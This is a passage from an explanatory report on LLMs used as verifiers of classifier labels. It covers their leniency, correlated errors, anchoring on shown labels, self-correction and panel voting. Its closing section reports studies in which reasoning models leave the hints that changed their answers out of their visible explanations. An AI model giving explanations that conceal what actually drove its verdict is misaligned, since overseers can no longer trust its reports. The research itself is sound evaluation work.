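More recent models were just as lenient in Tang and Qu's (2026) study, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one labelled acceptable and the other unacceptable. Researchers use such pairs to test whether a language model prefers the acceptable sentence. The labels are sometimes doubtful. One English benchmark labels "James is pleasant to flee from" acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable, but half of the people asked preferred the second.

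Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people. They counted a label as disputed if at most half of those people chose the sentence labelled acceptable, and 19 pairs had disputed labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna also chose the more natural sentence in each pair.

The LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people (93.4%). But they found only 9% to 20% of the disputed labels, while one person found 47%. None of the LLMs found the problem with the "James" pair.

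A single human judge is not a good verifier here either. The published figures imply that one judge rejected about 14% of the undisputed labels, while the LLMs rejected roughly 1% to 4%. For every verifier, including the five-person panel, fewer than half of the flagged labels were wrong, so flipping all the flagged labels would have introduced more errors than it removed. People are more useful than the LLMs for finding doubtful labels to review.

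All of these catch rates are imprecise because they are based on only 19 disputed pairs. The gap was also much smaller in Quebec French, where the LLMs found 38% to 46% of Tang and Qu's 112 disputed pairs and one person found 50%. In Dutch, the LLMs found 15% to 43% of the 38 disputed pairs and one person found 49%.

In these tests the LLMs labelled from scratch, without knowing which sentence was labelled acceptable in the benchmark. Tang and Qu also tried a verification prompt, which showed the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. On the English pairs, this raised the catch rate to between 28% and 40%, and the implied false-alarm rate to somewhere between 7% and 17%. The LLMs' F1 for finding disputed labels was at best about the same as a single person's, so the prompt mostly made them stricter.

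The false alarms also matter because they fall on particular kinds of items. Tang and Qu had Gemini rate each sentence separately and flag a pair if the acceptable sentence didn't get the higher rating. They then tested ten small open language models on the pairs whose labels people supported. The models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted.

Deleting every flagged pair therefore makes the benchmark easier. Doing so raised the ten models' average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random had no effect. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which were disputed, and missed 27 disputed pairs. In one pair that people supported, the only difference was that one sentence used the French word "copinages" and the other used the English loan "plugs". Although 92% of the judges preferred the French word, six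 of the seven LLM validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models got it right.

Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but they didn't test this. The rankings of the ten models hardly changed, so the problem mainly affects absolute scores. A project that cleaned its test set by deleting whatever an LLM rejected could overestimate how well LLMs do its task.

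### Why high agreement hides missed errors

In the grammar study, the LLMs matched human majorities more often than a panel of people did and still missed at least four in five of the disputed labels. Both can be true because agreement depends mostly on the right labels. For a verifier with catch rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f*,

agreement = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e·s*

When 5% of the labels are wrong, raising the verifier's catch rate from zero to 100% adds only 5 points of agreement. Rejecting an extra 5% of the right labels lowers agreement by almost as much. A verifier that accepts every label scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, so this is the baseline for any published agreement figure.

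| Verifier and task | Share of labels wrong | Catch rate | Agreement | Agreement from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, customer intents | 20% | 46% | 87.1% | 80% |
| LLM that accepts 96% and catches 25%, programming feedback | 7.6% | 25% | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming feedback | 7.6% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, English sentence pairs | 5.5% | 9% | 95.3% | about 95% |
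| One person, English sentence pairs | 5.5% | 47% | 86.9% | about 95% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest agreement, although it does little more than approve the existing labels. Llama is the only verifier here that clearly does better than accepting every label, partly because the classifier it checked made so many mistakes.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had LLMs mark answers to trivia questions, a simple task on which people almost always agree. Judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of the answers could still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. To estimate leniency, the researchers assumed that a judge applies the marking rules to some answers and guesses on the rest. Under this assumption, GPT-4 Turbo would say "correct" on 69% of its guesses and Llama 3 70B on 90%.

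They also found that leniency depends on the kind of mistake. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as listing Tudor monarchs as "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Many of a good classifier's mistakes are of the second kind, in that the wrong label is nearly right. For example, the invented post "I've been told I may have social anxiety" almost fits *diagnosed*, and two of 250 customer intents can differ by a detail.

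Models are also lenient when they judge things other than text labels. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), where models judge code meant to reproduce a chart, LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 98.1% of the good attempts but rejected only 9.4% of the bad ones. In *OSReward* (2026), where models judge whether an AI agent completed a computer task, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges, but a few models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, were strict.

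### Verifiers that reject too much

The clearest cases of LLM verifiers rejecting correct answers come from code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five LLMs a written requirement and a short program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. On MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks, GPT-4o caught 96% of the buggy programs but also rejected 36% of the correct ones.

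The models often rejected more correct programs when asked for more than a verdict. The table shows the share of correct programs each model rejected on HumanEval, another of the sets.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
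| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

When the prompt asked for a fix, the model gave its verdict first, so the text it wrote afterwards didn't cause the rejections. The request itself seems to have changed the verdict. Asking only for an explanation more than doubled GPT-4o's false alarms but slightly reduced Gemini's and Mistral's.

Several differences from label checking could explain why these reviewers were so strict. A program fails if it mishandles a single input, so a reviewer can nearly always find something to suspect, whereas a label only has to fit better than the alternatives. Jin and Chen's most detailed prompt also told the LLM to act as a senior engineer specialising in code review and to repair whatever it rejected. The bugs had also been planted, which may make them easier to spot than a good classifier's mistakes.

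The LLMs' reasons would also apply to labels, though. In the 4,190 wrong rejections with an explanation, the LLMs claimed a nonexistent logical flaw 48% of the time, relied on an unstated requirement 14% of the time and misread the requirement 12% of the time. A verifier for the anxiety project could wrongly reject a label because the author didn't name the doctor, which the project's rule doesn't require.

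Whether an LLM verifier tends to miss wrong labels or reject right ones depends on more than the task. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) used the same prompt to ask 12 LLMs to find made-up or inaccurate references in a list of citations.

| Model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
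| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

Claude and DeepSeek caught about the same share of bad references, but DeepSeek rejected over four times as many good ones. So some models are better at telling good references from bad, not just more or less strict. Gemini caught the smallest share of bad references in the table, but it would still be the best for overturning labels when errors are rare, because its break-even error rate is about 10%, compared with 15% for Claude.

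Extra information can make a verifier stricter too. When GPT-5.1 could look up references in databases, its catch rate rose to 96.7% and its false-alarm rate to 47.8%, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one search found no match. But in Tsymbalov's tests, Qwen with retrieval was stricter when it reasoned before answering and more lenient when it used a threshold. Differences between the samples may account for part of both changes.

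Replacing the model inside an existing verifier can also change which errors it makes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes verifiers that check an AI agent's work against a list of criteria. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 in one of them cut wrong acceptances by about 27 per run but added 238 wrong rejections. In another, the same change cut wrong acceptances by 78 and added only 44 wrong rejections. Error rates measured with the old model could therefore be badly wrong for the new one.

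Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifiers used in training LLMs and concluded that LLM verifiers lean towards accepting answers, with exceptions. On one set of maths problems, an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, in a test that used artificial wrong answers. Error rates can also depend on difficulty. One verifier in the survey rejected 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. A verifier that seems lenient on a typical sample can therefore still reject many of the right labels on borderline posts.

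An LLM can check formal notation without being too strict. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked a dataset that pairs English sentences with logical formulas and found 117 of 275 formulas wrong. Gemma 4 rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas, or roughly five. Because it raised so few false alarms, they could use its verdicts to direct human reviewers to the formulas most likely to be wrong.

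### Does a panel of verifiers help?

Taking a majority vote among several LLM verifiers helps little when all of them are lenient, because most of them accept the same wrong label. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of the 14 LLMs caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 LLMs reject it, raised the catch rate to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It catches about 140 of the 453 invalid items, up from 87, but it also rejects about 250 valid ones. Only about 36% of the items it rejects are actually invalid, so it is still unsuitable for overturning labels.

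The veto handles missing verdicts better. Nearly 10% of the LLMs' verdicts were unusable, mostly because the output didn't match the required format. A rule that needs eight votes for "valid" counts each missing verdict as a vote against the item, while a veto ignores it. But Jain and colleagues needed labelled data to find that requiring four votes for a veto worked best.

All 14 LLMs missed the same invalid items, at least a quarter of the total (the paper gives both 26% and 29%), so no voting rule could have caught them. Rejecting an item whenever any one LLM rejects it would catch most of the other invalid items, but it could also reject up to 42% of the valid ones, because only 58% of the valid items were accepted by all 14.

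The number of votes required can change the result as much as the choice of models. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three LLMs to look for mistakes in a dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 labels wrong. The count was 118 when at least two of the three models had to agree that a label was wrong, and only 38 when all three had to agree. Without gold labels, we can't tell which count is closest to the truth.

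Panels of LLMs help less than expected, mainly because their members make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families label sentence pairs from MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other. The gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. The LLMs labelled the pairs themselves rather than checking existing labels, so the results apply only indirectly to verification.

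To measure how much the nine judges overlap, Kohli computed the correlation between each pair's errors and put the average, φ, into a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes among *k* judges:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges and an average correlation φ of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges, *n*, is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise *n* above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as its best member alone (71.8%). On a second dataset, the panel did clearly worse than its best member, 77.7% against 84.2%.

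Two smaller panels fit this pattern. A majority vote of Tang and Qu's three LLMs found 11% of the disputed English labels, which is within the range of the three models' individual rates. Tsymbalov's ensemble of Qwen and Llama answered 65% of the labels with 83.3% accuracy. The fine-tuned Qwen alone answered 63% with 84.3% accuracy, so adding Llama raised coverage by two percentage points and lowered accuracy by one.

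Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Unanimous answers from Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9% of the time, but would almost never have been wrong if the judges had erred independently.

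## Why might a verifier repeat the classifier's mistakes?

Kohli's nine judges often made the same mistakes as each other, and a verifier can likewise repeat the classifier's mistakes. If both treat "I've been told I may have social anxiety" as a diagnosis, the verifier accepts the wrong label and its verdict adds no new information. This can happen because checking a label takes the same judgement as assigning it, because the two models learned similar patterns, or because the verifier is shown the classifier's label and is biased towards accepting it.

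### Is checking a label easier than assigning it?

Many systems in which an LLM checks its own work are based on the idea that checking is easier than answering. In Sudoku, the usual example, filling in the grid can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Early hopes for self-checking were high. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compared it to the way people improve through feedback and listed dozens of systems that used it.

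The argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one is weak for classification. A verifier can reject a wrong Sudoku solution by looking only at the finished grid, but to check the label *diagnosed*, it has to read the post and decide whether its author reports a diagnosis, which is the classifier's task again. With 250 customer intents, a yes/no question about one label saves the verifier from comparing every option, but two similar intents are just as hard to tell apart.

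Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar divide across nine benchmarks. Filtering answers through an LLM verifier helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths than on questions about science or everyday facts, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. None of the nine was a labelling task, but labelling is probably closer to the science and everyday-fact questions.

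Even when checking is easy in principle, an LLM may do it badly. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles. GPT-4 proposed a solution, checked it in a separate prompt and tried again if it rejected the solution, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, an ordinary program checked each solution and told GPT-4 only whether the solution was right.

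| Task | Solved, no checking | Solved, GPT-4 checks | Solved, program checks | Wrong solutions GPT-4 rejected | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic) | 5% | 3% | 36% | 89.6% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 40% | 55% | 60% | 81.4% | 15.5% |
| Blocksworld in disguised wording | 4% | 0% | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% |

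In graph colouring, a solution is right if no two connected points have the same colour, which a few lines of code can check. GPT-4 rejected right and wrong colourings about equally often, so its verdicts carried almost no information. In Blocksworld, it rejected wrong plans five times as often as right ones, and checking raised the share of problems solved by 15 points. When the same kind of problem was disguised with different wording, GPT-4 rejected nearly every plan. This suggests its checking relied more on familiar wording than on the rules.

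### What happens when LLMs check their own answers?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked LLMs to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. The test most like labelling was CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review, and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 79.5%. Huang and colleagues think that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards another one. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy also fell with all three wordings of the request they tried, from 84.0% to between 74.5% and 81.5%.

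Earlier studies had reported large improvements on the same questions. Huang and colleagues traced these to a loop that used the answer key to stop revising once the answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%. Random guessing with the same help would have reached 87.9%, because two more guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of the wrong answers. With so few options, nearly all the improvement comes from knowing which answers are wrong.

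Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed this research and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets LLMs correct themselves on general tasks. Besides using answer keys, some studies had given the model a poor first prompt and put the missing instructions in the request to revise. The survey did find conditions in which self-correction works:

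- The answer splits into parts that are easier to check, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside the model, for example from running code.
- Developers fine-tune the model to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples.

A single label doesn't split into parts, though a labelling rule with several conditions sometimes does.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the negative view, reporting that self-correction improved accuracy without outside feedback. The 2026 results covered earlier vary with the task and the model's starting accuracy, and LLMCorr's self-check had uncertain effects. The evidence for training is more encouraging. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained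 to do so, and that they also became better at judging other models' solutions. Li and colleagues' depression verifier had to be fine-tuned before it did better than accepting every label.

### Checking another model's answers

A classifier and an LLM verifier are different models, so the more relevant studies compare models checking their own answers with models checking each other's. Lu and colleagues did this with 37 models from seven families. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

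Stronger models gained little from checking their own answers, possibly because they already check while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Training Qwen models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at checking answers from other model families.

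Other studies have found similar results. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. Han cites Ken Tsui's tests of 14 open models, which failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors. The models caught the same errors when these came from an outside source, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

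*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven benchmarks, selecting answers by agreement among a panel of models from several families was correct more often than having one model judge its own candidate answers. This is weaker evidence about the effect of model family, because the panel also had more models.

These results are fairly encouraging for a BERT-type classifier checked by an LLM, since the two differ more than most pairs in these experiments. But verifier gain counts only the answers the verifier accepts. The solving model can retry after a rejection, so rejecting a correct answer only adds time. A system that overturns labels loses a correct label each time the verifier wrongly rejects one, so its accuracy could fall even with a good verifier gain.

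### How shared errors lower the catch rate

Suppose a two-label classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 posts, and an LLM that labels the same posts on its own is wrong on 60. The verifier accepts the classifier's label when it matches the LLM's. The share of the classifier's errors it catches depends on how many of those 60 posts the classifier also gets wrong.

| Posts both get wrong | Correlation between errors | Catch rate | False alarms | Right verdicts | Accuracy if software overturns every flag | Accuracy if a perfect reviewer checks every flag |
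|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no correlation) | 0 | 94% | 54 | 94% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 30 | 0.34 | 70% | 30 | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| 60 | 0.76 | 40% | 0 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The catch rate falls from 94% to 40% while the share of correct verdicts stays the same. People who know only their LLM's accuracy can't tell which row applies to them.

Correlation between the classifier's and the LLM's errors makes no difference to automatic overturning here, because the final labels are the LLM's. It matters when people review the flags, because they can't correct an error that the LLM didn't flag. However, shared errors also help reviewers by reducing false alarms.

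With more than two labels, the classifier and the verifier can both be wrong and still disagree, in which case the verifier flags the label. The verifier misses an error only when both models choose the same wrong label.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of LLMs chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

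Models can easily share more wrong answers than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. Flawed questions also increase the overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 LLMs in the study got "wrong", but at least some of that agreement came from errors in the test. When a classifier and a verifier agree on a label that differs from the gold label, the gold label may be wrong.

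Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to the 60% on the first leaderboard. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they were from different companies. So switching to a stronger verifier from another company could still leave much of the overlap in errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is closer to labelling by written criteria. The LLMs' deviations from human ratings correlated with each other at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high as a measure of shared LLM mistakes, because any inconsistency in a human rating counts as an error for every LLM at once.

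*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found more variety among leading models checking AI agents' work against lists of criteria. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding tasks, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but was more lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed strict about facts and formatting in those reports. Models may differ more in how they apply written criteria than in which facts they get wrong, which would help a label verifier.

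The studies above compare LLMs with each other, so they provide little evidence of how much an LLM's errors overlap with those of a BERT-type classifier.

### Why repeated checks run into a limit

Han's theory also covers errors that the verifier never catches. Suppose it accepts a share *b* of the wrong labels every time, however often it checks them. If the classifier is right on a share *p* of posts, and the verifier never rejects a right label, the accuracy of the labels that survive any number of checks is at most

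*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With a classifier that is right on 90% of posts and a *b* of 30%, this limit is 96.8%.

Two verdicts per label are enough to estimate how much repeated checks overlap. Take a sample of the classifier's known errors and have the verifier check each one twice. If *m*₁ is the share it accepts on one check and *m*₂ the share it accepts on both, the correlation is

ρ = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

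If the verifier accepts 40% of the labels on each check and 30% on both, the correlation between the checks (ρ) is 0.58. Two independent checks would both accept only 16%. If ρ is high, the project should look for a different kind of check instead of repeating this one.

More checks can reduce accuracy when the verifier also rejects correct labels. In one of Han's calculated examples, half the answers start out correct, and each check accepts on average 67% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the surviving answers peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after 20, because correct answers that reliably pass are rarer than wrong ones that do. Han has tested the theory only on simulated data.

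### When an LLM made the training labels

The verifier's and classifier's mistakes are likely to overlap most when an LLM labelled the classifier's training data. Han names a shared training distribution as one source of shared blind spots, and in this case the classifier learns directly from the LLM's answers.

Suppose an LLM misreads 80 of 1,000 posts, and a classifier trained on its labels copies its label on 95% of posts, whether the LLM is right or wrong. The classifier then makes 122 errors: 76 copied from the LLM and 46 of its own. If the same LLM acts as verifier and reads the posts the same way, it flags 50 labels, of which 46 are wrong. Its flag precision is 92%, and overturning the flags raises accuracy from 87.8% to 92%. But its catch rate is only 38%, because it accepts all 76 copied errors.

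If the project also used the LLM's labels as gold labels, the verifier would appear to catch every error without a single false alarm.

A classifier trained on an LLM's labels can average out random errors over thousands of examples, but it will learn the errors the LLM makes consistently. If the LLM always treats "I've been told" as a diagnosis, the classifier will too. The classifier and verifier can also come to share more mistakes over time at companies like the one Tsymbalov studied, where the verifier's verdicts help build the next training set.

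### Does showing the label change the verdict?

A verifier can also repeat a mistake because it has seen the classifier's answer. Psychologists use the term anchoring for a similar effect in people, whose estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect in a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. The system's classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, chooses from three labels and was right on 219 of 441 messages. GPT-4.1 judged the other 222 messages twice, once without the classifier's label and once with it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

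| GPT-4.1's answer on the classifier's 222 errors | Old label hidden | Old label shown |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong label | 146 | 181 |
| The right label | 48 | 25 |
| The other wrong label | 28 | 16 |

Showing GPT-4.1 the label cut its catch rate from 34% to 18%. Telling it only that the message was under revision had almost no effect, so the label itself probably caused the drop.

The first column is also a rare direct measure of the errors a classifier and an LLM share. Even without seeing the old label, GPT-4.1 missed 146 of the classifier's errors, and anchoring added only 35 more. When GPT-4.1 was wrong too, it chose the classifier's wrong label 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This may be an unusually bad case, because GPT-4.1 was right on only about 49% of all messages, no better than the classifier.

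Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages (10.2%) it had originally got right. A real verifier would have seen the correct label on these messages, and anchoring on it would probably have prevented some false alarms, since GPT-4.1's answers without a label disagreed with 52 of the 219 correct labels.

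Anchoring on the classifier's label can help or hurt, depending on whether the classifier or the LLM is more accurate, as in Xu and colleagues' tests with RoBERTa's labels. Seeing a label doesn't always make the LLM more likely to agree with it. In Tang and Qu's work, a prompt that showed the label made their models stricter.

Simple prompt changes only partly helped. A warning to disregard earlier judgements reduced switches to the shown wrong label from 17 of 167 to 7 of 163. But on the classifier's real errors, GPT-4.1 with the warning still corrected fewer when it was shown the label (22.5%) than when it wasn't (29.7%). When asked for step-by-step analysis instead, it corrected 22.5% with the label and 36.9% without it. In a separate test where GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, neither instruction reduced the effect of showing it an earlier low score.

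### Labels on past cases

If the prompt includes similar past cases, their labels can still anchor the verifier even when the classifier's label is hidden. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to approve or deny requests under written policies, and showed them three past cases with recorded decisions. In one request, a customer who has played a game for three hours wants a refund because an update removed an advertised feature. The policy guarantees refunds only for under two hours of play. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries when three similar cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

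Across 65 borderline requests, switching the recorded decisions on near-identical past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek was only 9 points. The effect was also small on requests that weren't borderline. A cascade sends the verifier posts on which the classifier has low confidence, so many of them may be borderline posts, where stored labels have the most influence.

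The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often when shown past cases that deserved approval than when shown ones that deserved denial. The requests may have looked weaker compared with the stronger cases. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators would approve as for those they would deny, so DeepSeek can't just have been correcting its own mistakes.

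The past cases retrieved for the verifier often come from the classifier's own training data. If several "I've been told" posts in that data are mislabelled, the classifier learns the error, and the verifier then receives the same posts as evidence.

### Which remedies help?

Using a verifier from a different model family is most useful when the classifier is an LLM or was trained on an LLM's labels. In the second case, the verifier should not be the model that produced the labels. A BERT-type classifier trained on human labels is already very different from any LLM. The effect of sharing a developer was also small in Kim and colleagues' data, which suggests that switching developers won't remove most shared errors. If the different verifier is also weaker, the false alarms it adds could outnumber the extra errors it catches.

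In blind labelling, the LLM labels the post without seeing the classifier's label, and software then compares the two. This keeps the LLM from anchoring on the classifier's label and provides a replacement label when the two disagree. But it doesn't reduce the errors that both models make, which caused most of the misses in the compliance test. It also withholds useful evidence from the LLM when the classifier is the better model. Software can still use that evidence by weighing the two labels afterwards, as LabelFusion does.

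Outside evidence is the only one of these remedies that can help when both models misread the same text. For the invented post, the author's earlier posts might mention a psychiatrist's diagnosis, or say that the suggestion came from a friend. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that LLMs can improve answers when they have reliable outside information, but they also point out that many studies gave this information only to the correction step. A fair test would give the same documents to a model that labels from scratch. If that model does equally well, the second step may be unnecessary.

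Retrieved cases need more care than retrieved facts because their labels may be wrong. Yao and colleagues tested a check in which an LLM decides each past case again from its facts before the main model sees it. They deliberately reversed a quarter of the stored labels. Without the check, these errors shifted approval by 18 points when they were random and by 40 points when they fell on the cases most likely to be retrieved. The check reduced the shift to under 10 points in both tests. But the checking model introduced errors of its own, and on the study's main measure the check missed the target of a 70% reduction. Showing the main model the cases without labels worked about as well against random errors, but it would also hide the annotators' unwritten conventions.

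## Do the verifier's explanation and confidence show when it is right?

Most verifiers give a reason with each verdict, and some also give a confidence. Both are some indication of whether the verdict is right, but a weaker one than a fluent explanation or a stated "95% confident" suggests. If either reliably separated right verdicts from wrong ones, a project could act on the trustworthy verdicts and send the rest to a person.

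### Verdict first or reasons first

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. ALEX's examples put the verdict first, so the written reasons can't have produced it. When a prompt asks for reasons first, as that of Adam and colleagues does, the reasons can influence the verdict. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before the visible reply. Their verdict may depend on that chain of thought even if the reply opens with the verdict, but it can't depend on the short explanation that follows.

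Reasoning before answering made only a small difference to accuracy in Tsymbalov's tests. When the models answered with a single token instead, agreement with the experts fell by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, although Qwen's catch rate fell by seven points. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the model. When told to skip the reasoning, weaker LLM judges often became much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

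Even reasons written before the verdict may not decide it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. The probability often jumped in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left it unchanged. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predicted the final answer from the internal activations of two large reasoning models. On easy recall questions, they could predict it long before the written text revealed it. On hard science questions, the answer depended more on the reasoning.

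Models also seem to need the steps for arithmetic. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted two small Qwen models during school maths problems. The models had the right answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

Checking whether a post reports a diagnosis is probably more like answering the recall questions, because it requires little reasoning. A verifier may therefore produce its verdict early and use the rest of its explanation to justify it, except perhaps on borderline posts.

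### Does the explanation mention what drove the verdict?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that actually influenced the answer. They can't observe those factors directly, so they add one by asking the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

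*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing explanations by adding hints to prompts to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models prompts containing features such as an expert's suggested answer. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the feature. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

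Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning relied openly on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
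| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% |

The earlier answer and the professor's opinion are the hints most like a classifier's label in a verifier's prompt, because all three supply an existing answer to the question. The models acknowledged these two hints least often.

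The percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is measured. When Young counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of LLMs, the acknowledgement rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could explain the gap.

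By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their hidden reasoning in about 87.5% of the cases where it influenced their answer, but in their visible reply in only 28.6%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its replies. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt only told the models to select an answer, so many replies may have been too short to include the hint. Either way, a project that stores only the visible explanation loses most of these mentions.

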